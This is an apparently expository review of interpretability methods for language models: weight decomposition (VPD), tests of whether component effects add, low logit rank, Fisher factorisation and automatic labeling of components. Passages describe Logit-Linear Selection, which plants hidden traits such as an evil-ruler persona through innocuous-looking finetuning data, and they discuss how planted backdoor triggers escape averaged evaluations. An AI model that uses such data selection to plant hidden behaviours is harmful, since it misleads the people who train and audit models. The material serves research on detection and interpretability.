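*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. It found 96 active components. In the first MLP layer, one was active only on "obe", one only on "Bryant" and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for one athlete in the original model made that athlete's correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other's. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete,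 so "links Woods to golf" would be a better label than "golf". But two sentences can't show what else these components do. Christensen and Smith also warn that, with so little data, training can write new computations into components that are unused on these sentences.

VPD added the adversary and the frequency loss. The adversary made a large difference on language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without it, an adversarial search could find masks that made the predictions worse than random.

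### Splitting a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text and code. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left the embedding and unembedding alone. Of the 38,912 components available to VPD, 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On a typical token, about 205 components had an importance above zero, or 2.1% of the live ones.

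The researchers tested how much of the model these components capture by dropping the remainder Δ and measuring prediction error on held-out text under different masks. They also report the share of pretraining compute recovered, which is the fraction of its training compute the original model had used when it had the same error.

| Masks | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
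| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components intact | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep components with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Keep components with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Use g itself as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep components with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 seems mild when measured by probability but large when measured by training. The probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth on average (a geometric mean). But the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the components marked as important miss most of what it learned after that. The only comparison Bushnaq and colleagues found was a sparse autoencoder on one layer of GPT-4, for which the equivalent figure was 10%. VPD replaces every layer and does about as well or better, though the two models may differ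 in how efficiently they used their training compute.

Random masks also do better (2.84) than removing every unimportant component (2.94), so the components with an importance of zero must together still do something useful. Part of the gap arises because training never optimises directly for masks that either keep or drop each component entirely. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training on those masks would easily give near-perfect scores, but that the scores would then mean little.

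The adversarial results are much worse. They come from 128 texts of 512 tokens, with the adversary free to alter only what the components' importances allow:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary has made the model far worse than that by changing parts that supposedly don't matter.

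The random masks give some assurance that a component labeled "German text" can usually be weakened on English text, along with a random set of other unimportant components, without much harm. They don't give that assurance for every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking whether the decomposition holds up under the removals people would realistically make. This standard seems sensible, but it means that anyone planning to delete 50 components together should test that deletion rather than rely on 50 separate importance values. Even if all 205 labels on a token were perfect, they would describe a model that predicts noticeably worse than the real one.

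Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that would still predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When they deleted everything outside the set, six components were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. Some of the six carry the idea of femaleness forward from "princess", and others respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. But an adversary adjusting the components outside the set could push the probability below 0.0005. When the set had to withstand an adversary, the search kept 150 components, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The six components are enough to produce "her" when the rest are deleted, but they leave out whatever suppresses the competing predictions.

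### Are the components coherent, and are they the same ones every time?

Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test to judge whether a component's examples have something in common. They gave a language model several texts on which the component is active and one on which it isn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. They compared VPD's components with the features of transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers using a few learned features at a time. When importances below 0.1 counted as inactive, VPD's components scored about as well as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, and better than those of transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is. VPD's scores were much lower when the weak importances were included.

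The threshold is defensible, since dropping importances below 0.1 raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95, but it excludes cases where a component has low importance from the test. The judge in an intruder test also never sees a label, so a high score means that there is a pattern to describe, not that the label describes it correctly.

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders have a known problem called feature splitting. Give them a larger set of features to learn and they tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, so the "right" label depends on a setting that the researcher chose. VPD's rule should discourage this, because the narrow copies would interfere with one another whenever a mask left several of them on. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original capacity. The number of live components stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders'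 count grew almost in step with their capacity. (The count is lower than 9,972 because here a component had to be active at least once per million tokens.)

This is good evidence that the number of components isn't an artefact of the capacity, but weaker evidence that the components are the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also checked what share of the components in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one (output directions with a cosine similarity above 0.5). The share was 57.0% for one type of transcoder and 2.7% for VPD. They read the low figure as a lack of splitting, but VPD's components often lack any close match in another run. Across runs that differed only in their random seed, the best match for a component had an average similarity of 0.48 for the U vector and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrix. That is well above the 0.01 for untrained matrices, but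 features from layer-by-layer transcoders reached 0.61 to 0.81.

A label therefore describes a component from one particular run. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, and suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two researchers could describe their components accurately and still end up with different lists, as with the two versions of the rank-two LoRA. Before saying that a model "has" a component for something, it would be worth checking whether one also appears in a second run.

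### What the automatic labels caught and missed

Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the 10,000 components that were most often active. For each component, it received up to 30 passages in which the component's importance exceeded 0.1, with up to 20 tokens of context on either side. It also received the component's place in the network, how often it was active, and statistics on the tokens where it was active and the tokens the decomposed model predicted there. It was instructed to give far more weight to importance than to activation, and to return an eight-word label and a short explanation.

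A label can describe when a component has a large activation or when the model depends on it, and the two can differ. For example, component 308 of the query matrix in layer 1 has a high activation on "is", "seems", "appears" and similar verbs in general. But it is mostly important after "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", and usually unimportant in phrases like "she is". An attention layer's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. A query has an effect only when a key matches it, and the two key components that match this one respond to words like "it" and "there". So "linking verbs" describes what the component detects, and "linking verbs after 'it' or 'there'" describes when the model depends on it.

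Many of the labels fit well. One value component responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and one key component responds to newlines and end-of-text markers. But Bushnaq and colleagues found that the labels for two query components, 149 and 497 in layer 1, left out that they tend to be active on the tokens right after the first token of a text. This is probably because the describer was given passages and token statistics, but not each token's position in the text. The describer could have noticed that many passages were cut short on the left, but the words themselves would have had little in common. The labels also left out other things, such as the role of one MLP component in predicting object pronouns.

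Components that are active nearly everywhere are similarly hard to label from their active passages. Query component 316 in layer 1 is important on 96.7% of tokens, so a sample of its active passages is more or less a sample of ordinary text, too general to support a specific label. Bushnaq and colleagues instead worked out its role from the weights. Its match with one key component is strongest at short distances, which would make tokens attend to those just before them. When they ablated component 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every attention head that had attended to them strongly, whereas ablating other query components made no visible difference.

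### Two edits that relied on what a component does

If a component really does a particular job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model finish every emoticon as a surprised face, like ":o". They chose one of six components in an MLP matrix of layer 2 that are active on the eyes of emoticons and have low or zero activations elsewhere, even on a colon in ordinary text. They kept V and replaced U with

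−α u_o / ‖u_o‖

where u_o is the direction in the unembedding matrix that raises the logit of "o", and α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because this component's activation on emoticons is negative.

The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRAs on the same matrix to produce the same change. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed predictions on nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed predictions on the rest of the data more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated components.

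Goodfire, the interpretability company where the core team works, presents the edit in its *Paper Summary* as a demonstration that VPD finds real mechanisms in the model. The edit supports the claim that V picks out emoticons, because a V that also responded to other colons would have produced many stray "o"s. It can't support any claim about what the component originally promoted, because it discarded U. The researchers also measured success only on tokens where the component was already active, so they would not have noticed any emoticons that it misses.

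A smaller study, from a hackathon at Goodfire, relied more on a label. The researcher wanted to destroy the same model's ability to predict German while keeping its English, and trained only multipliers on existing components, starting with 16 chosen by a ranking. This worked, but it usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian too, because the training objective, by mistake, protected only English. Most of the 16 labels referred to foreign languages in general. Only one, on a value component in layer 3, mentioned German and no other language, so the researcher tried again with that component alone.

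When only a single number was trained, about four tokens of German text were enough to raise the error on German to the level of uniform guessing, with less than 0.1 of extra loss on English. LoRAs on all the matrices needed 32 tokens. The researcher acknowledges that this comparison favours the component, because the decomposition and labelling had already used plenty of German text. The edit barely harmed performance on French and Spanish, although nothing in the training protected them. A LoRA on the same matrix damaged both, so the choice of matrix doesn't explain the difference. The edit did damage performance on Italian, and the component's examples suggested that it wasn't purely German.

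So the label made a useful prediction about three languages that weren't used in the training, and it was right about two of them. It's less clear that the model depends on this component for German, because the best solution gave the component a negative multiplier, which reverses its effect whenever it is active. Reversing a component can do a lot of damage even if deleting it would do very little. The study also didn't try this kind of edit on a sparse autoencoder feature, so it doesn't show whether VPD's components are better for it.

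### Limits

Bushnaq and colleagues give model size as the main limitation. A four-layer model with 67 million parameters is tiny, and much of what it does well is simple. They note that many of its components deal with closing brackets and other delimiters, and think this may be because few other prediction tasks are easy enough for it. Nobody can tell from this model whether the components of a large one would be as easy to label. VPD is also sensitive to several of its settings, and larger models will probably need a larger importance network and more adversarial steps.

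They expect that a better adversary would make the decomposition considerably more robust. They would also like importances that better reflect how much each component is needed, since the current ones mostly sort components into needed and not needed. VPD also keeps the number of components in use low, but that number is only a proxy for how simple the computation is. A rank-one matrix is simple, but later layers may use its output in complicated ways, and there is no accepted way to measure that complexity.

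The method also assumes that a model uses different parts on different inputs. If the model needs two functions on every token, the importance loss is the same whether VPD separates them or leaves them mixed, and splitting them lowers the frequency loss only if each part is then needed less often. This could matter for safety, because a disposition that affects everything a model writes might be such a function.

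For finetuned models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the weight difference alone. That would give components of the actual finetune without training a LoRA as a substitute, but they haven't tried it.

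## Assumptions about the model's predictive distribution

VPD's small language model needs about 205 components on a typical token. Even if each had an accurate description, such as "raises the probability of German words", nobody could predict the next token from the descriptions without assuming something about how the predictive distribution responds when several components act at once. Researchers often leave that assumption unstated, although different assumptions give different predictions.

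### Averaging and adding

This table shows an example with two components, A and B, and a vocabulary of three tokens. The first three rows come from running the model with neither component, with A alone and with B alone. The last two rows are predictions for running both together.

| Components running | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A alone | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
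| B alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both, if predictions average | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Both, if log-probability shifts add | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The averaging rule treats the text as coming from one of several hidden sources z, such as different authors:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

Here x is the context and y is the next token. If A and B stand for two authors and the context makes them equally likely, the prediction is the average of their two rows.

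Under the adding rule, each component adds a fixed amount to each token's log-probability, and the softmax then rescales the result. Adding to a log-probability multiplies the probability. A and B each halve the probability of token 1, while A also doubles that of token 2 and B doubles that of token 3. Together they give 0.5 × ½ × ½ = 0.125 for token 1 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for each of tokens 2 and 3. These three values sum to 1.125, and dividing by that total gives the last row.

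Both rules fit the first three rows perfectly, so testing components one at a time can't tell them apart, but running both components together can. If token 1 then comes out near 0.11, that rules out every weighted average of the first three rows, not just the equal mixture, because any such average gives token 1 a probability of at least 0.25. A result of 0.02 would rule out both rules and suggest that the components interact.

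The test needs held-out contexts because the mixture has adjustable weights, and choosing new values of p(z|x) for every context can fit many results after the fact. Researchers should fit the weights, or a way of computing them from the context, on one set of texts and test them on another. The adding rule needs the same split if each component has a fitted strength. It also makes sense to choose contexts in which both components are normally active, since forcing them on elsewhere may put the model in a state that never otherwise arises.

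### Mixtures of authors

A mixture distribution is a natural assumption for a model trained on text by millions of people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses z for a speaker's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. Pretraining minimises the KL divergence from the distribution of the training text to the model's distribution. With enough representative data, the model's distribution should therefore approach that of human text, which is a mixture over the people who wrote it.

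If a model matches the human distribution, it should assign human replies about the same per-token probability as replies it generates itself. Kang and colleagues tested this on seven pairs of models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a pretrained model and the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. The pretrained models came close, but the instruction-tuned models assigned much higher probability to their own replies than to human ones. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning gives the model a single assistant's voice, so the personality part of z hardly depends on the context any more.

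This is good evidence about the overall output of pretrained models, but it doesn't show that their components correspond to authors. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, for example by letting each z stand for one possible next token. The formula is informative only if the sources are few and each makes consistent predictions across contexts. A component labeled "German author" should then make German nouns, names and punctuation more likely together. The mixture also looks like a worse starting point for finetunes of instruction-tuned models, which include the Qwen model with 448 rank-one components.

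### Adding to the log-odds of a concept

Averaging and adding can both be right at different levels. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the model's prediction as a mixture over hidden concepts. They then assume that steering and examples in the prompt change the weights of that mixture by adding to the log-odds of a concept:

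log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here c is a target concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and c′ is its absence. The steering strength is m, the number of examples in the prompt is N, and the other four parameters are fitted. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior odds and each example adds evidence, but less than the one before, at a rate set by α.

With made-up values, the right-hand side could be m − 4 + √N. Without steering (m = 0), the persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples. Steering at m = 2 lowers this to 4 examples, and steering at m = −2 raises it to 36.

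Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with yes/no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers in the style of one of five personas. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answer probabilities at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. The correlation between the predicted and actual number of examples at which the persona takes over was 0.97.

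These are strong results for a formula with four fitted numbers, though correlation tends to be high whenever both curves rise from near 0 to near 1. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual prompts. More importantly for component descriptions, the experiment combined a steering vector with examples but didn't combine two steering vectors.

The formula also has limits. The effect of steering on the log-odds was roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and tapered off beyond that. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

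The yes/no format also hides the fact that a component can have a constant effect on the log-odds of a concept but a varying effect on those of every word associated with it. In that format, each concept corresponds to one answer, so the two have the same log-odds. Suppose instead that the next word is "Haus" with probability 0.8 in German text and 0.1 in other text, and that the odds of German text start at 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by nine, three times in a row, raises the probability of "Haus" from 0.17 to 0.45, 0.73 and then 0.79. The log-odds of German text rise by 2.2 each time, but those of "Haus" rise by 1.39, 1.20 and 0.34.

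### Low logit rank

A more general argument for linearity concerns whole passages of text. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arrange a model's logits in a huge matrix. Each row is a history h, meaning the beginning of a text. Each column pairs a future f, a passage that might follow, with a token y that might come after it. The entry is the centred logit

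L(h; f, y) = log p(y|h, f) − the average of log p(y′|h, f) over all tokens y′

A model has logit rank d if this matrix has rank at most d for every choice of histories and futures. Equivalently, every history has a vector φ(h) of d numbers and every column has a vector ψ(f, y), with L(h; f, y) = φ(h)·ψ(f, y). The history then affects later predictions only through the d numbers in φ(h). If two components shift φ(h) by u and v, and the shifts add, then their effects on every later logit also add.

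For a single next token, low rank follows from the architecture, because the unembedding computes all the logits from one activation with a few thousand coordinates. Golowich and colleagues found that approximately low rank also holds over longer futures. They built a matrix from up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, keeping 50 likely tokens for each future. Its i-th largest singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo 7B. When α is above 0.5, a fixed rank gives a fixed accuracy however large the matrix becomes, while below 0.5 the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix. An untrained copy of the smaller OLMo 1B had an exponent of about 0.374, so the structure emerges in training.

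However, 0.536 is only just above the threshold. Later that year, in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that the average error of a rank-d approximation to OLMo2 1B's logits fell roughly as d^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. They prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn an approximately low-rank model by querying its logits, but their guarantee requires the error to fall much faster with rank than it did in the experiment. A low-rank approximation is a useful summary of these models, but a poor basis for precise predictions about individual tokens.

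The linear structure is good enough to generate text with. In their first paper, the three researchers approximated one prompt's row of the matrix as a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. To find the weights, they first had to run the model on the target prompt with a set of futures. They then generated a continuation by applying the same weights to the other prompts' logits, without running the model on the target prompt again. This worked even when the other prompts consisted of randomly shuffled tokens. The predictions were closer to the model's real ones than those of an earlier training checkpoint.

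Logits from different prompts combine linearly to a surprising degree, but it doesn't follow that components do. Two components could each shift φ(h) in a known direction when acting alone but shift it in a third direction when acting together, and the matrix would still have low rank.

### Logit-Linear Selection

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, use the low-rank assumption to predict what a model will learn from finetuning data. They start with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They also write a system prompt s, an instruction placed before the conversation, that describes a target behaviour such as loving owls. Each item gets the score

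w = [log Pr(r⁺|s, p) − log Pr(r⁺|p)] − [log Pr(r⁻|s, p) − log Pr(r⁻|p)]

If the owl instruction raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −20.0 to −19.6 and that of the rejected response from −22.0 to −21.9, the score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Logit-Linear Selection keeps the highest-scoring items and finetunes a model on them without the instruction.

The reason this should work appears in Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, one of the paper's authors. Under low logit rank, with ∅ for an empty system prompt,

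w ≈ [φ(s) − φ(∅)] · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]

The first bracket is the direction in which the owl instruction moves the model. The second is the direction in which training on the item moves it. Syla and Li assume that finetuning mainly changes φ(∅) and leaves ψ nearly unchanged. Items unrelated to owls can still push the model slightly in the owl direction, and these pushes accumulate. If 10,000 items each push by 0.01, the total is 100. If they each push by 0.1 in an unrelated direction with random signs, the total is typically about 10.

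The experiments supported this. Finetuning on the selected items made models prefer a chosen animal or take on the persona of an evil ruler, even after the researchers had filtered out items directly related to the target behaviour. Models trained on selected English text answered in another language. According to the abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same selected items had these effects on models with different architectures. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered prompts describing the hidden trait from such data.

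These results would be hard to explain if small log-probability shifts didn't accumulate. But the selection only has to rank the items roughly correctly, so it would also succeed if the effects combined in a way that preserved their order but not their size. This makes it weaker evidence for exact addition. The results do show that a description based on reading the training examples can miss what a finetune learned from them.

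### Small changes and the Fisher matrix

A more cautious assumption covers only small changes. For a small change δ to a model's weights θ,

D(p_θ ‖ p_θ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The Fisher matrix F depends on the context x. It is the average of ggᵀ over tokens y, weighted by the model's probabilities p(y|x), where g is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. The formula has no linear term in δ because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0.

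The same approximation works for changes to the logits, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, so we can check it on the three-token example. Component A shifts the log-probabilities by (−0.69, 0.69, 0). The formula gives a divergence of 0.165, and the exact value is 0.173. B gives the same values by symmetry. If the two shifts add, the formula gives 0.54 for both components together, and the exact value is 0.46. These changes are large enough for the approximation to lose some accuracy.

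The example also shows that divergences don't add even when log-probability shifts do. The two separate values sum to 0.35, less than the joint value of 0.46. In the formula, the difference comes from the cross term δ_AᵀFδ_B, which is 0.21 here because both components lower token 1. Summing the KL divergences from ablating each component is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the damage from ablating both.

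Matena and Raffel, in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, turn the approximation into a way of finding components. Their method, NPEFF, which they first presented in a 2023 preprint, computes a Fisher matrix for each example and splits all of them into shared pieces:

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Each hⱼ is a direction in the space of weights, and Wᵢⱼ measures how sensitive example i is to changes in that direction. Substituting this into the first formula gives a divergence of about ½ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (hⱼ·δ)², so each component contributes separately to how far the prediction moves. A describer can then look for what the examples with the largest Wᵢⱼ have in common.

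A full Fisher matrix F for a model with billions of weights would have quintillions of entries. NPEFF instead stores a thin matrix G with GᵀG ≈ F and compresses its rows with random projections. Matena and Raffel applied the method to a 360-million-parameter model on four text tasks, with 512 or 2,048 components per task.

NPEFF uses the Fisher matrix because the matrix covers the whole predictive distribution. Earlier methods grouped examples by the gradient of a single log-probability. If a context could continue with either "Haus" or "house", the gradient for "Haus" mostly reflects the parts of the model that favour "Haus". A version of NPEFF that uses only the gradient for the top prediction takes less compute. It did about as well when there were few possible answers, but with more answers it missed some of the factors behind a prediction.

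The researchers could also convert a component back into a change to the model's weights and use it to selectively disrupt that component's role. But because the term is squared, moving by δ or by −δ gives the same approximate divergence. An NPEFF component therefore identifies which examples are sensitive, but not which tokens it promotes.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, keep the sign by taking the gradient of the divergence between an example's output and the output on another, randomly chosen example. They then find weight directions that move the first output towards or away from the second. In a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions, their method found all five mechanisms, but with a 19% error in reconstructing the gradients, which they link to interference when several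 features are active at once. They could switch off a mechanism in that network by moving far enough along its direction, but this was less straightforward in models with a more complex loss landscape. Ablating a component is usually a large change, so a prediction of its effect from a local analysis still needs testing.

### Removing several groups at once

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested additivity directly by ablating groups of components in combination. They studied a common error in Llama 3.1 8B. In the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes the wrong answer "Tokyo" more likely. They looked for attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) whose removal raised the margin, defined as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one.

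The prompts covered 19 types of relation in four families. For each type, Zheng and Shi formed three groups of heads with no overlap: a global group that mattered across all relations, a group for the family, and a group for the specific type. They removed different combinations of the groups and fitted

Δ = β₀ + 2.936 G + 1.009 F + 1.159 S

Δ is the change in the margin. G, F and S each equal 1 if the researchers removed the corresponding group (global, family or specific) and 0 otherwise. The fitted formula predicts that removing the global and family groups together raises the margin by β₀ + 3.945. If the two groups interacted, the actual change would be larger or smaller than this. The additive formula explained 57.2% of the variance (R² = 0.572), and adding every possible interaction term raised this only to 57.8%.

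This is decent evidence that the groups' average effects add. Zheng and Shi also report a correlation of 0.995 between the two formulas' predictions, but that isn't separate evidence. When one least-squares fit extends another on the same data, the correlation between their predictions equals the square root of the ratio of their R² values, which is 0.995 here.

Interactions may still matter on individual prompts. Both formulas leave over 40% of the variance unexplained, and an interaction that helps on some prompts and hurts on others would average out. The researchers also included only the prompts on which the distractor had lowered the margin by at least 0.5, about three quarters of the total. The margin compares only two tokens, so its additivity is little evidence of additivity in the rest of the distribution.

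Another of their results suggests that heads in the global group may interact. Removing the 20 top-ranked heads recovered 0.207 of the margin lost to the distractor, removing 40 recovered 0.724, and removing 80 recovered 1.464. The second 20 heads added more than twice as much as the first 20, although they ranked lower. The ranking may be imperfect, or some heads may matter more once others are removed.

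Additivity can fail this way whenever components are redundant, because removing both can do far more damage than removing either one. Thresholds cause similar failures. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, t − 1), where t is its total input. If A and B each add 0.6 to that input, neither has any effect alone, but together they produce an output of 0.2. A description of either component based only on its individual effect would miss its role. The adversarial masks for VPD relied on such combined effects among many components that seemed unimportant individually.

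### Models with an additive concept layer

Instead of hoping that effects add, developers can build a model in which they have to. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, which learns to fill in masked tokens. They inserted a concept layer between the last activation h and the unembedding. It splits the activation into three parts:

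h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum of vectors for known concepts. Each has a written label and a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the context. The second part, û, does the same for a larger number of unknown concepts without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains, h − k̂ − û. The unembedding is linear, so the logit of any token y splits exactly:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

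W_y is the row for token y in the unembedding matrix. A concept in k̂ with strength kᵢ and vector Kᵢ adds kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to that token's logit. Only differences between logits matter, so the useful quantity is how much more a concept adds to one token's logit than to another's.

The split is exact for any set of concept vectors, even a random one, because the residual includes whatever the concepts leave out, which makes h̄ equal h. The claim that the concepts explain the prediction therefore depends on how little the residual contributes and on whether the labels are right.

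Training therefore discourages the model from relying on the residual ε by randomly dropping it. One loss trains the known concepts, which come from a library of over 33,000, to match labels on passages of text. Another trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones leave out, and a third penalizes correlations between the two. Madsen and colleagues also require an explanation to report the residual's contribution and to cover at least a stated share of the prediction.

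Much of the prediction can remain undescribed even when the residual is small. Suppose the known concepts add 1 to the difference between two logits, the unknown concepts add 4 and the residual adds 0.1. The concept layer accounts for 98% of the difference, but the concepts with written labels account for only 20%.

A label can also be incomplete. For example, a concept labeled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which the researchers call concept leakage. The concept's contribution to the logit would still be exact, but its label would be misleading. The penalty on correlations doesn't rule this out, because it only removes linear dependence, and only between known and unknown concepts.

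The design also guarantees additivity only in the last step. Changing the strength of one concept while holding the rest fixed changes the logits by exactly the predicted amount. But the 8-billion-parameter network that computes the strengths is nonlinear, so a change to the prompt or an earlier layer can alter thousands of strengths at once. When the model generates text under steering, each new token also becomes part of the context for the next one.

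The loss in performance appears moderate. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. For existing models without such a layer, additivity still needs to be tested.

### What a low average can hide

Most of these tests report a single average over many contexts. Golowich and colleagues, for example, take the mean KL divergence over all pairs of histories and futures. Their later definition of approximate low rank likewise requires a small error only on average, for texts drawn from the model's own distribution. They chose this requirement because it fits real models better than a worst-case one would, but it has a serious drawback for judging descriptions.

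A set of descriptions might predict a model's output almost perfectly on 9,990 of 10,000 contexts, with a divergence of 0.001, but have a divergence of 5 on the other ten, which contain the trigger for a planted backdoor. The average divergence would be 0.006, which looks excellent. Reporting the 99th percentile wouldn't help, because the failures make up only 0.1% of the contexts. If the test texts don't contain the trigger at all, no summary of the results can reveal the problem.

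Even within one context, the divergence can be small when the predicted probability of an important token is badly wrong. Suppose the model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.05 and the descriptions predict 0.0001. The divergence from the model to the prediction is 0.26. If the two values are swapped, the error is still a factor of 500, but the divergence is only 0.05. KL divergence weights each token by the model's probability for it, so it penalizes missing a behaviour more than predicting one the model doesn't have.

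A useful report therefore gives the largest divergences as well as the average, and includes separate results for the contexts in which each component is most active. If a description includes a claim about rare contexts, such as prompts with a particular trigger, the test set needs enough of them to measure the error there directly.

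## Writing descriptions from examples and scoring them on held-out text

Researchers usually describe a component by collecting texts that activate it, showing them to a language model and asking what the texts have in common, as OpenAI did for neurons. A second model then uses this description to predict which unseen texts will activate the component.

### Choosing the texts

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a widely used version for sparse autoencoders:

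1. Run the model on a large sample of text (they used 10 million tokens) and record each feature's activation at every token.
2. For each feature, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active. Mark the active tokens and note how strongly the feature responds.
3. Show the excerpts to a describer, in their case a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and ask for a short label.
4. Draw 100 other active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones.
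5. Give a judge model the label and these excerpts, and ask it which ones activate the feature.

The choice of excerpts in step 2 changes the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the most strongly activating excerpts were concise and good at ruling out inactive texts, but failed on texts with weaker activations. Labels written from excerpts sampled across the whole range worked better on weakly activating texts, though some were too broad to mean much. Testing only on the most strongly activating texts would have hidden this difference. A rank-one LoRA component also needs two sets of excerpts, one for positive activations and one for negative.

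Inactive texts need to be chosen as carefully as active ones. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A hundred random inactive excerpts may not contain the word "stop" at all, so the broad label would pass. Researchers can test it by adding near misses, such as "the bus stop", which fit the label but leave the feature inactive. They can find these by searching for tokens that usually activate the feature in places where its activation is zero. Near misses help the describer as well as the judge. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores need better inactive examples.

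More excerpts help a little. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) raised the number from 5 to 50, and its scores for autoencoder features improved by 0.02 to 0.04 on scales with a maximum of 1. But 32-token excerpts, however many there are, will not reveal that a component depends on something 500 tokens earlier or on a token's position in the text. The automatic labels for VPD's components also missed dependence on position.

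### Adding the tokens a component promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues add evidence from the component's output in two ways, so that the describer doesn't have to guess what the component promotes. One method applies the logit lens to the component's output vector and gives the describer the 50 tokens with the highest logits and the 50 with the lowest. The other runs the model on 32 random prompts, with and without the component forced to a high activation, and lists the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

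One study compared excerpt-based labels with logit-lens labels for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. In 41 cases the two labels had much the same meaning. In 23 the logit-lens label was more general, in another 23 the two combined into a fuller description, and in 13 they had no clear relation. One feature was active on text about political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. The sample included only features for which both labels had passed a test, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

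Describers should use output evidence to correct a label when the label is about what the feature promotes, or when the active excerpts have no visible pattern. Paulo and colleagues found a feature late in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation. Given a label written from excerpts, the judge picked out active texts only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. To predict when this feature is active, a describer would have to work out when the model is about to mention someone's reputation. Noticing which words the feature promotes is much easier. On average, features with low scores on this test did slightly better on a score based on steering.

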